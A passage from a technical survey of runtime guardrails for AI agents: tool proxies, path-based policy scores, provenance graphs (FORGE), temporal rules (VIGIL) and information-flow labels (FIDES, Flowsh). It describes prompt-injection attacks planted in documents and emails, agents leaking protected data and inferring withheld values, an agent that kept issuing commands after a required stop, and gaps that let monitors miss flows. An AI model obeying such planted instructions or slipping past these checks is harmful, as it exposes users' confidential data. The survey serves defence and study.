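A check at the tool has the most information about a call's effect. Suppose A sends the report to "partner-contacts", a mailing list that contains Alice and Bob. A check in A's process may have only the list's address, while the mail service has the names of everyone who will receive the message. But the mail service can usually look up only what A's credential permits, not which recipient the manager named for this job.

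Millstone and colleagues try to combine these advantages by putting a proxy in front of the tool. The platform identifies the calling agent to the proxy, and the proxy keeps the credential so that the agent never holds it. A component called a connector translates each call into the resources, records and fields it affects. The proxy can then narrow a database query before it runs or remove fields from the result. In the sales report example, A could request all customers and receive only the approved ones, without their phone numbers.

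The researchers, who work at the data company Redpanda, tested this design in 3,621 trials with four models and mock versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. In the main comparison, agents with only written instructions about what they could do failed in 57.6% of trials, while agents with both the instructions and the proxy failed in 0.2%. Four answers still contained protected values that the agents had never received but had worked out from other information. In another trial, an agent learned something from the number of rows left after filtering.

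Checking more than once makes sense for the sales report. The company could check B's approval in the agent's process, where it is easy to find, and check the final list of recipients at the mail service. Both checks should use the same written conditions, because separate copies will come to differ as people edit them.

### The cost in unfinished work

People who dislike strict rules say that they stop agents from doing useful work, and the measurements partly support them.

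| Policy check | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Conseca, file and email tasks | 70% | 60% |
| Fixed rule against deletion, same tasks as Conseca | 70% | 61% |
| Proxy in front of the tool, business systems | 79.1% | 60.9% |

How many tasks an agent can complete depends heavily on the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian also tried a fixed policy that blocked every change to files and email, and the agent completed none of their 20 tasks because all of them required a change. With Conseca, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did under the lenient fixed policy, and Conseca was much more selective about what it allowed. When the researchers planted an email asking for security messages to be forwarded, Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent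 emails. The lenient policy blocked only deletion, so it couldn't make that distinction.

Some tasks failed because of the agent rather than the policy. Conseca sometimes refused a step that wasn't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the simple agent in the test couldn't find another way. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a current model would probably recover more often.

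Completion rates can also make a system without rules look better than it is. An agent that finishes the sales report by reading every customer's record completes the task, but not in a way the manager authorised. When Millstone and colleagues counted only tasks that agents finished without exposing protected information, the proxy raised the rate by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). The 18-point loss in the table therefore includes work that the company wouldn't have wanted done that way.

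Other systems had almost no reported loss. Shi and colleagues found that Progent kept task completion at about the same level, and ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls. Ten calls are too few to show much, because a check that refuses a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

The delay is small when ordinary code makes the decision. AgentSpec's conditions took about 3 milliseconds to evaluate in coding tasks that lasted 25 seconds on average, and MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. Having to confirm requests is a larger burden on users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed a confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

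## Forbidding sequences of steps

Checking each tool call separately can miss a leak that takes two calls. Suppose agent A also answers questions from the finance team, so it may read a restricted file on customers' payment disputes. It may also email Alice. If A reads the file and then includes a line from it in the sales report it emails her, each call passes its own check, but restricted information leaves the company. Removing either permission would prevent the leak but also stop A from doing one of its jobs. The company needs a rule such as "no outside email after reading a restricted file", and a system can apply that rule only if it has a record of what A has already done.

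### Judging a step by what came before it

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for such rules. They start from the execution path, the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far in a task. Each step has a type (a model call, a tool call or a delegation to another agent), an input and an output. Before the next step runs, each policy j calculates a score:

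π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, including what the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the path so far.
- s* is the proposed step. It has a type and an input, but no output because it hasn't run yet.
- Σ is a record shared across all agents. It holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

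The score is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same score, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later. A language model can still judge a draft, but its verdict then becomes a step on the path and an input to the policy, like any other step.

Kaptein and colleagues treat ordinary access control as a special case. It returns 0 if the agent may take this type of action and 1 if it may not, and it ignores the path, the shared record and even the step's input. This describes a plain list of tools better than it describes the Cedar rule for sending the report, which checked the recipients and compared the file with the version B had approved. B had approved that version in an earlier step, and another component had stored the approval where the rule could read it. A rule that checks a single call can therefore enforce a condition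 on earlier steps, provided that something reliably records them.

### Four rules and one combined score

Kaptein and colleagues give several example policies. Four of them apply to the path or the shared record:

| Rule | Score for the proposed step |
|---|---|
| Approval before external action | 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and nobody has approved one on this path; otherwise 0 |
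| Data sensitivity | Highest sensitivity level read so far, divided by the top of the scale, if the step sends data outside; otherwise 0 |
| Information barrier | 1 if the agent has accessed data on one side of a barrier and the step involves the other side; otherwise 0 |
| Step limit | Rises steadily with the number of steps and reaches 1 at the maximum |

A policy engine, the component that runs the checks, combines the scores into one:

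v = 1 − Π(1 − π_j)

Suppose A wants to email the report after 10 of its 50 permitted steps. The most sensitive data it has read is at level 3 of 5, the path contains an approval, and no barrier applies. The score is then

v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2)(1 − 0) = 0.68.

Without the approval, the last factor becomes zero, so v is 1. One certain violation is enough to set v to 1, whatever the other rules return.

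The organisation sets thresholds for the score. A step with a low score runs. A higher score pauses the agent so that the engine can add a reminder to its context or ask a person. The highest scores block the step and end the task.

### How far to trust the score

The value 0.68 does not mean a 68% chance of a violation. The sensitivity rule's 0.6 comes from a rank, level 3 of 5, and it is the same whether the email goes to Alice, whom the manager has authorised, or to Bob, whom the manager hasn't. The step count is even less related to leaks. If A took 40 steps to write the same report, v would rise to 0.92.

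Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments and call calibration the central open problem. Testing whether steps that score 0.7 are violations about 70% of the time would require many recorded paths, each with a judgement on whether it broke a rule. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a version of the policy engine that instead treats the scores as measures of severity.

Multiplying the factors also treats the possible violations as independent. Even if 0.6 and 0.2 were real probabilities, the chance of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. It would be 0.6 if the less likely violation happened only alongside the other, and 0.8 if the two never happened together.

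Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, warn that assuming independence can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains several tools. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send someone outside the company text that draws on two messages. A classifier gives a 0.45 chance that the first message refers to a protected client, and a 0.25 chance that the second does. A monitor that compares each figure with a threshold of 0.5 lets the text through. Assuming independence, the chance that at least one message refers to the client is 0.59, but without that assumption it could be as high as 0.70.

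Their method calculates an upper limit on the overall risk that holds however the individual risks are related. Exact calculation quickly becomes too slow as the number of uncertain facts grows, so they use an approximation that never understates the risk but may block more legitimate actions. They show how to get the initial probabilities by testing each tool, such as a detector of personal data, and taking a cautious upper limit on its failure rate. But they assume that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail, which would be false if a customer worded a letter to fool the detector.

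Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the combined score. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a v of 0.65, so the engine may stop a step that no single rule would have stopped. They recommend running a new policy in a log-only mode before enforcing it.

For the sales report, yes-or-no rules are probably better. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to take this form. If every rule returns 0 or 1, v is 1 when the step breaks any rule and 0 otherwise, so independence no longer matters. The sensitivity level can still help decide when to ask a person.

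### A short record instead of the full history

The policy engine doesn't have to reread the whole path before each step. It can keep a small record and update it as the agent works:

| Latest step | Highest sensitivity | Approved | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieves the records | 3 | no | 1 |
| A drafts the report | 3 | no | 2 |
| B approves the draft | 3 | yes | 3 |
| A changes a figure | 3 | yes | 4 |

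Kaptein and colleagues call such a record a sufficient statistic, meaning it holds everything the rules need from earlier steps. Updating it takes the same short time no matter how long the path is.

The last row shows a flaw in the approval rule. The rule requires only that the path contain an approval, so A could now send a figure that B never saw. To fix this, the company could reset "approved" to "no" after every edit, or store a hash of the approved version, as in the Cedar rule.

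The highest sensitivity level causes the opposite problem because it never falls. If A opens the disputes file early in a run, every later outside email gets a high score, even one that only arranges lunch with Alice, because the rule responds to what A has read rather than what the email contains. Labels that travel with the data can help show whether an email contains anything from the file.

### Tracing what an action depends on

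Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep much more of the history. Their system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Policies are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A rule for the disputes file could look like this:

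```
Restricted(e) :- OpensRestrictedFile(e).
Restricted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Restricted(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Restricted(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first line marks the event of opening a restricted file. The second passes the mark to every event that depends on a marked one, through any number of steps. The third blocks an outside message that carries the mark. If agent A reads the file and mentions it to agent B, and B's comments reach a third agent that sends email, FORGE blocks the email even though its sender never opened the file.

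The arrows show possible influence, because nobody can tell which parts of its context a model used. FORGE treats each model response as depending on every message the model received. For a single agent with one long context, the Datalog rule therefore blocks nearly the same emails as the rule "no outside email after reading a restricted record". The graph is more useful when agents keep separate contexts, because an agent that has received nothing derived from the restricted record can still send outside email.

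Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE on an agent that had to summarise a document containing a planted instruction to send secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a written rule against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials and still completed all five legitimate email tasks.

Another test of FORGE used a drug-safety system in which several agents consult US drug-label data. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval in every new session. The agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both cases. FORGE lengthened the average run from 59 to 67 seconds, mostly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again. The checks themselves took a median of less than one millisecond in a separate test on customer-service tasks.

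The cost was much higher on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Progent also used. The agent ran on GPT-4o, with a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE, checking where each action and its details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential actions after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

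The two FORGE policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the more precise one let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks. The strictest policy would be useless for the sales report, because customers' letters are untrusted text and A could never email Alice after reading one.

Enforcement can increase the number of completed tasks. On an airline customer service benchmark, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. This is probably because each refusal includes the rule the agent was about to break, so the agent can correct its next attempt.

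SEAgent, from Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, uses a simpler graph of users, agents, tools and databases. Each rule has an outcome, a pattern to find in the graph and a condition on the labels of the things it finds. This version suits the sales report:

```
Goal ask
Path tool:$R -> * -> tool:send_email
Rule R.privacy=="PERSONAL"
```

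It requires asking the user before sending any email that follows a path from a tool that returned personal data. The star matches anything in between, including other agents. Ji and colleagues' own email rule denies the email outright if the data is both personal and highly sensitive, so it would block the report to Alice if the customer records carried both labels.

SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo, where 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. But Ji and colleagues measured its effect on legitimate work with other benchmarks. In one of them, SEAgent wrongly flagged none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed more. FORGE lost many legitimate AgentDojo tasks, so SEAgent may too. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule.

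Any system that checks history has to decide how far back to look. SEAgent clears both its graph and the agent's context after each user request. If it kept the graph, a web search last week could count against an unrelated action today. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction planted by that search could stay in the agent's context with no record of its origin. When a new request needs earlier material, SEAgent restores the text together with its links in the graph. This seems right, because a monitor's history should go back as far as the agent's memory does.

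### Requiring steps in a certain order

Other rules concern the order of events. VIGIL, described by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, has six basic forms for them. Four are enough for the sales report:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Absence | A never emails Bob |
| Precedence | A sends the report only after B has approved it |
| Until | After an edit, A doesn't send the report until B approves again |
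| Response | After sending the report, A deletes its copy of the records |

The other two forms set a deadline for the response, or judge only the state of things at the end of the run.

A rule can also require two steps to concern the same item, as in "send x only after B has approved x". Li and colleagues found a case where this matters in a recorded run of a system for self-driving cars. The agent estimated how the camera was moving and, without checking the estimate, used it to pick out moving objects. It ran a check later, but only on the final output. A rule that could be satisfied by any check would have missed the problem.

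VIGIL turns the events of a run into a list of facts. Before each call, it runs an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, to check whether the facts contradict a rule. If they do, the solver identifies the step at fault.

Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce a similar order on a coding agent. Before the agent could publish code, every edit had to be followed by a security scan that covered it. In their example, the agent wrote a search feature that let attackers send commands to the database. The feature passed its ordinary tests, but FORGE blocked publication because the new code had not been scanned. A scan then found the flaw, the agent fixed it, and FORGE allowed publication after the next scan passed.

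To test VIGIL, Li and colleagues assembled 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They gave each system the same policies and runs:

| System | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Many violations in this set depend on the order of events or on a link between two steps, which VIGIL is designed to detect. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL found 99.3% of violations, AgentSpec 96.7% and Progent 95.0%. A company whose rules mostly concern single calls would therefore gain little from checking earlier steps as well.

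VIGIL's errors had two main causes. First, it misses steps hidden inside a script. In one run, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, and VIGIL recorded only that the script had run. Second, the language model that translates written rules into VIGIL's forms can mistranslate them, which causes false alarms. It once turned a limit on bulk calendar changes into a limit on all changes, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. The translation also takes most of the time, about 4 seconds per run, compared with 0.27 seconds for the solver's check.

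Li and colleagues then tested VIGIL on 216 runs of published skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that agents can install. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. Under one skill from the data company Databricks, the agent was supposed to stop if a command-line program was out of date. The version check didn't give the required result, but the agent kept issuing commands. The researchers had replaced outside programs with harmless stand-ins, so this part of the study shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked but doesn't show how well agents would have recovered.

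### Checking before, during and after a run

Some rules about sequences can be checked before a workflow runs. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that extracts a workflow's graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit and tests it against a developer's rules. APSIS looks for known wiring faults, whereas Agentproof can check, for example, whether a person must review the work between two sensitive actions. The program checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Across 18 workflows, missing human reviews were a common fault.

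Such a check covers every run at once, but only if the graph contains every possible transition. A LangGraph node that jumps to "send" with a `Command` could make the result wrong if the graph omits that jump. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that static analysis can't verify plans an agent makes during a run, as most realistic agents do.

Nikolaou and Eckhoff (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the agent's plan before it calls any tool. Their program converts the plan into a finite-state model and searches it for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the agent as an example of what to fix. There are no actions to undo because the agent hasn't called any tools yet. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study showing that this kind of search works on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

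For the sales report, the earliest useful moment differs from rule to rule:

| Rule | When a check can settle it |
|---|---|
| No route leads from drafting to sending without a review | Before deployment, if the graph shows every transition |
| Nobody has changed the agent's prompt or tools since the company registered it | At the start of the task |
| The plan doesn't read restricted files before sending email | Once the plan exists, if the agent has to follow it |
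| The report is the version B approved | Just before sending |
| A deletes its copy of the records after sending | At the end of the run |

Blocking a call can't enforce the last rule, because A breaks it by doing nothing. VIGIL evaluates such rules when the run ends. The company could turn this one into a condition that a check can enforce, for example by withholding A's next task until the copy is gone.

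Checking the logs afterwards can reveal a leak, such as an email to an outsider, but only an earlier check can prevent it. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) therefore checks strict limits before or during an action and softer limits, such as a budget for a period, afterwards. But sometimes a company can only get logs, because an outside service runs the agent and offers no way to intercept its calls.

### Information barriers between agents

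A barrier between two parts of an organisation is harder to enforce, because each agent's path may look harmless. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then asks the trading agent for help. The reply contains information from the trading side, so the advisory agent holds both kinds of data. Its path would show the violation if it had opened both files itself, but the path contains only one file and a reply. The trading agent's path contains only files it was allowed to read.

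The bank therefore needs to note in the shared record, Σ, which side each agent's data came from. When an agent finishes a delegated task, the agent that receives the result should inherit at least the first agent's highest sensitivity level and any barrier labels. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much more it should inherit. In the sales report example, if B opens the disputes file while reviewing the draft, A's sensitivity level should rise too when it receives B's comments.

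The shared record must also be up to date. If the advisory agent opens the deal file and messages the trading agent before the record registers that the file was opened, the check allows the message. Kyvvu's version accepts short delays in updating the record, and Kaptein and colleagues say it may miss violations when many agents act at once. FORGE instead holds each decision until its policy engine has received all the recorded events the action depends on. Zhou and Zhang describe another system, Bounded Agents, whose guarantee against forbidden combinations assumes that it admits actions one at a time. Making agents wait is probably worthwhile for the strictest barriers.

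Palumbo and colleagues also built barriers in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that normally shares one memory across all of a user's conversations. They split it into four agents with separate memories, one each for private matters, the user's manager, project colleagues and an outside client. FORGE let the agents question each other in only four of the twelve possible directions.

In one test, the manager's agent asked when the user was free. The private agent's first answer mentioned medical appointments and stress over a failed pitch. FORGE blocked it, and a second attempt, written without access to the private notes, gave only the free and busy times. A language model decided whether to block the answer, so a cleverly worded one could still get through. In another test, the client asked about an unreleased product. FORGE withheld the answer unless its graph contained an approval from a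 vice-president. Rewording the answer could not get around this rule, but once the approval existed, the rule did not limit what the answer revealed.

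## Controlling what data a step may use and what it may disclose

A system has to record who may receive each piece of data and attach that record to anything the agents produce from it. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a lunch invitation to Alice from an email that leaks the disputes file.

### Reading, using and disclosing

The database permits agent A to read the approved customer records, but that permission doesn't determine what A may use them for. The manager wants a sales report and hasn't agreed to let A use the records to pick customers for a marketing call. Permission to disclose is narrower still, because A may share only the reviewed report, and only with Alice.

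*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes ordinary access control as a gate because it only allows or denies requests for access. In practice, permission to read a record tends to become permission to use and disclose it, because once the record is in a model's context, the model can use it in any later step and include it in any message it can send.

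Each call to a hosted model also discloses everything in the model's context to the provider. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes that these calls are harmless, and its system checks data only before a tool runs. The paper adds that a system can also check data before each model call where that assumption doesn't hold. The assumption probably holds for a company whose contract allows the provider to process customer data. Any other company has to treat the provider as a recipient of the data.

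### Labels at the source and a check at the exit

Information-flow control methods limit what happens to data after someone has read it. Each piece of data gets a label at its source. When a step combines several pieces, a fixed rule determines the label of the result. Before data leaves, a check compares its label with the destination.

The simplest scheme has two levels, public (L) and secret (H), with the order L ⊑ H. Data may move up this order but not down, so public text may go into a secret file while secret text may not go onto a public website. Combining the two gives the more restrictive label:

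L ⊔ H = H

Two levels can't distinguish Alice from Bob. A more useful label lists everyone who may read the data, and the combined label is the intersection of the lists. Suppose the manager is considering three people at the partner company, Ana, Ben and Cy, as recipients of the sales report. All three may read the customer records. Agent B's review comments mention a pricing dispute that only Ana and Ben may know about. If agent A merges the comments into the report, its label becomes

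{Ana, Ben, Cy} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}.

A message with permitted readers S may go to recipients R only if R ⊆ S, meaning every recipient is a permitted reader. The report may therefore go to Ben but not to Cy, and an email addressed to both fails the check. The original records keep their own label, so Cy could still receive a version that A wrote before it read the comments.

Labels can also record how far to trust data. *SPA* (2026) explains that these integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs, whereas confidentiality labels keep sensitive data away from unauthorised destinations. The usual integrity labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If the merged report also drew on untrusted letters from customers, it would carry the pair (U, {Ana, Ben}).

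Integrity labels come closest to expressing a permission to *use* data. A rule for the mail tool can require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source while accepting untrusted text in the body. A customer's letter may then influence what an emailed report says but not who receives it.

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two conditions. A consequential action requires a trusted context, and data may be sent only to its permitted readers. A company can require both conditions or accept either one. If it accepts either one, A may send the report to Cy, who isn't a permitted reader, as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision. This stops an attacker from causing a leak, but the model could still leak data by mistake. The looser policy is common because it blocks less work, but the manager of the sales report would want both conditions.

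Labels also don't track information that an agent reveals through its choice of actions. If A sends Alice a standard greeting only when a customer has missed a payment, Alice can learn about the missed payment even though the message contains nothing secret. Costa and colleagues exclude these indirect flows from their guarantee because preventing them would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after an agent reads a secret.

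### Why labels spread through a language model

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace which inputs affect a result. A line of code that adds two prices doesn't depend on a customer's address stored elsewhere. A language model doesn't keep its inputs separate in this way. After reading B's comments, A might describe a customer more cautiously without mentioning the dispute.

By default, label systems therefore make the same cautious assumption as FORGE and give everything a model writes all the labels in its context. Once A has read B's comments, it can't send Cy even a lunch invitation from the same conversation. Researchers call this build-up of restrictions label creep, and it is the main practical weakness of information-flow control for agents.

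One response is to work out which inputs influenced the answer. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that identifies the influential messages and then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without the other messages. Other methods estimate the influence and keep the original answer. *Sightline* (2026) tested such a method on AgentDojo with a small Qwen model as the agent. The method removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed real data flows in 3.9% of episodes. That may be acceptable for reducing false alarms on internal notes, but for customer data it means relying on an estimate instead of a guarantee.

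### Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, take a different approach and keep restricted data out of the main model's context. Both build on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planner model decides which tools to call, and a separate, quarantined model processes untrusted text. In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, a request to summarise customers' letters for Alice would run like this:

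1. The planner calls `read_letters`. The software stores the letters in a variable and gives the planner only its name, `#letters_0`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `#letters_0`. That model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable, `#summary_0`.
3. The planner calls `send_email` with Alice's address and `#summary_0` as the body.
4. The software replaces the name with the text, checks the labels and sends the email.

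If a letter contains "also copy Bob", the quarantined model may repeat the phrase in its summary, but that model can't send anything, and the planner never reads the summary. Alice might still receive an odd or misleading summary. The variable holding the summary keeps the letters' label, so hiding the text from the planner doesn't make it less confidential.

Hidden text causes difficulty when the next step depends on it, for example if the manager asks A to deal with whatever the letters request. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what tools return during the run. In FIDES, the planner may open a variable, but the planner's context then takes on the variable's label, which limits what it can do afterwards. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as "yes" or "no". A policy may then allow actions based on the answer, because untrusted text can influence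 only one bit. However, even one bit can disclose a secret, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of a one-word answer.

In the 2025 tests, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same strict rules, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner when both ran on OpenAI's o1, and 8% more on GPT-4o. But systems of this type completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than agents with no such rules, which made them seem much less useful.

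Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a February paper from largely the same Microsoft group, object to that comparison. Real products ask a person to confirm consequential actions, so an agent without labels reaches its high completion rate only with unlimited human help. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed and the tasks it finished without any. On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, they found:

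| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels, but no variables | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner which labels and rules apply, so that the planner can look for a route that won't trigger a refusal. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make next. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data (mark it as trusted). If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

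With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the legitimate tasks in WASP only require the agent to comment on a post or upvote it. It can do either without reading the post, whereas a customer's complaint is harder to deal with unread.

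Kolluri and colleagues preferred to have Prudentia ask the user about each outgoing message rather than ask the user to relax a confidentiality label. They chose this design because whether it is right to release private data depends heavily on the situation.

### Following labels through files and commands

FIDES and Prudentia work with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as sending an email. Many agents also have a shell, which runs typed commands, and a single command can start other programs that read files and contact websites. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, a paper from November, extend labels to this setting. Their system, Flowsh, doesn't try to predict what a command will do. It runs the command in an isolated environment and records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts. The command's label combines four parts:

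ℓ(command) = ℓ(agent's context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then applies them if the label permits. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can recall a request that has reached a server. It stores labels with the files, so if agent A saves B's comments and opens them in a new conversation a week later, the limit on who may read them still applies.

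Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with conventional sandboxes, which apply a fixed list of permitted files and sites. They ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office tasks, such as managing email and researching related work. In half of the tests, an ideal reviewer approved every harmless request and refused every attack, while in the other half no reviewer was available.

| Set-up | Tasks completed with a reviewer | Requests per completed task | Tasks completed without a reviewer | Successful attacks without a reviewer |
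|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

The attacks were a severe test because the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output as soon as malicious text reached the model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh made 22.5 times fewer requests than the lax sandbox and completed 67.8% of tasks instead of 77.5%. Some of that loss is unrelated to labels and occurs because Flowsh ends every program when its command ends, which breaks tasks that need a background server.

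The 58.8% combines two very different results. Without a reviewer, Flowsh completed all 24 runs whose inputs were either entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and confidential data. The sales report belongs to the second group if A reads customers' letters alongside their records. In that case, labels alone would let A finish it unattended only if Alice were already permitted to read everything A had opened.

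Flowsh also uses the looser policy, which allows a disclosure if the context is trusted *or* the recipient is a permitted reader. Its results therefore cover attacks rather than an agent's own mistakes. Kim and colleagues say a company can remove the trusted-context option, but they expect this to lead to more approval requests.

### How the layout of a team spreads labels

When several agents work together, labels also spread from one agent to another. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (November 2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues asked how much of this spread a designer could prevent by arranging the agents differently.

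They built a simulator with no language model in it. A task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator assigns the calls to agents at random and marks some of them as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call, or receives text from an agent with a sensitive label, takes on that label and keeps it for the rest of the task. Labels in this model only ever tighten. The researchers measured the lost usefulness of a layout as

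loss = tool calls that run with a sensitive label / all tool calls.

The study compared ten layouts for communication between agents, using more than 9,000 generated tasks of 4 to 20 calls each. In a mesh, every agent can message every other. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours. In a star, or hub-and-spoke layout, all messages pass through a central orchestrator, and in a hierarchy they pass through managers and a supervisor. Five other layouts had random links. The tenth was an ideal layout, redrawn for each task, with direct links between exactly the agents that needed each other's results.

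With five working agents, 20 calls per task and four sensitive calls, the star layout lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, the hierarchy lost about 4 more and the ring about 3 more. The mesh did as well as the ideal.

A central orchestrator spreads sensitivity labels because it reads everything it passes on. Suppose agent A sends customer records to agent B through an orchestrator. The orchestrator is then labelled sensitive. When it later passes a public price list from a third agent to a fourth, the fourth is labelled sensitive too, although it has received no customer data. In a mesh, A sends the records directly to B, and no other agent's label changes. LangChain's supervisor, which picks helpers turn by turn, plays the same role as the orchestrator.

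Across the nine fixed layouts, those with a higher density of links (the share of possible links that exist) tended to lose less usefulness, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss. Losses also tended to be greater when the average route between agents was longer, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. These correlations measure how consistent the patterns were, not how large the differences were. On a task of 20 calls, a difference of 5 percentage points is one extra call with a sensitive label, and the simulator doesn't determine whether a policy would have blocked that call.

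Using more agents reduced the loss, because each agent's separate context stops some of the spread. But the number of links to monitor in a mesh grows with the square of the number of agents, from 10 links for five agents to 190 for twenty. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network as a compromise, noting that linking each pair of agents with a probability of 0.3 takes 70% fewer links on average than a mesh. However, the network they tested at that setting had a density of 0.7, which saves only 30%, so the compromise looks less attractive than they imply.

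Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents helped in every layout. For the sales report, one agent would handle all the customer data while others look up public prices or format the document.

No layout removes the problem, because some steps need sensitive data. The draft depends on the customer records, and the email to Alice depends on the draft. Even the ideal layout passes the label along that chain, and the simulator has no way to loosen it. Variables could help the star layout more than rearranging it would. An orchestrator that passed on only the name `#records_0`, without reading the contents, would not need to take on the records' label. Gregory and colleagues didn't simulate this.

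### Loosening a label on purpose

If labels only become stricter, someone eventually has to loosen one to get useful work done. Declassification is a deliberate, authorised release of data beyond what its label allows. For example, if the label on internal customer records lists only employees, the manager's decision to let Alice have a report based on those records is a declassification.

*Agent libOS* (2026) cites an older classification of such releases by what information someone releases, who may release it, where and when. In the sales report example, the manager may release the reviewed version to Alice through the mail service at any time before Friday. Agent libOS, a system for running agents, ties each release to the exact content, the recipient and the versions of the source data, and allows it only once. Adding Alice to the records' label would be easier, but it would also let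 A send her the raw records.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, concentrate on what an agent can do after a refusal. Their labels pair a list of readers with a level of trust, much as in FIDES. Suppose agent A has merged B's comments into the report and tries to send it to Cy. APPA refuses, and it also tells A which registered remedies could make the call acceptable. Reading more data can't be one of them, because that can only shorten the list of readers. The possible remedies are:

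- A person or program with the necessary authority can approve this exact call. The approval works once and leaves the label unchanged.
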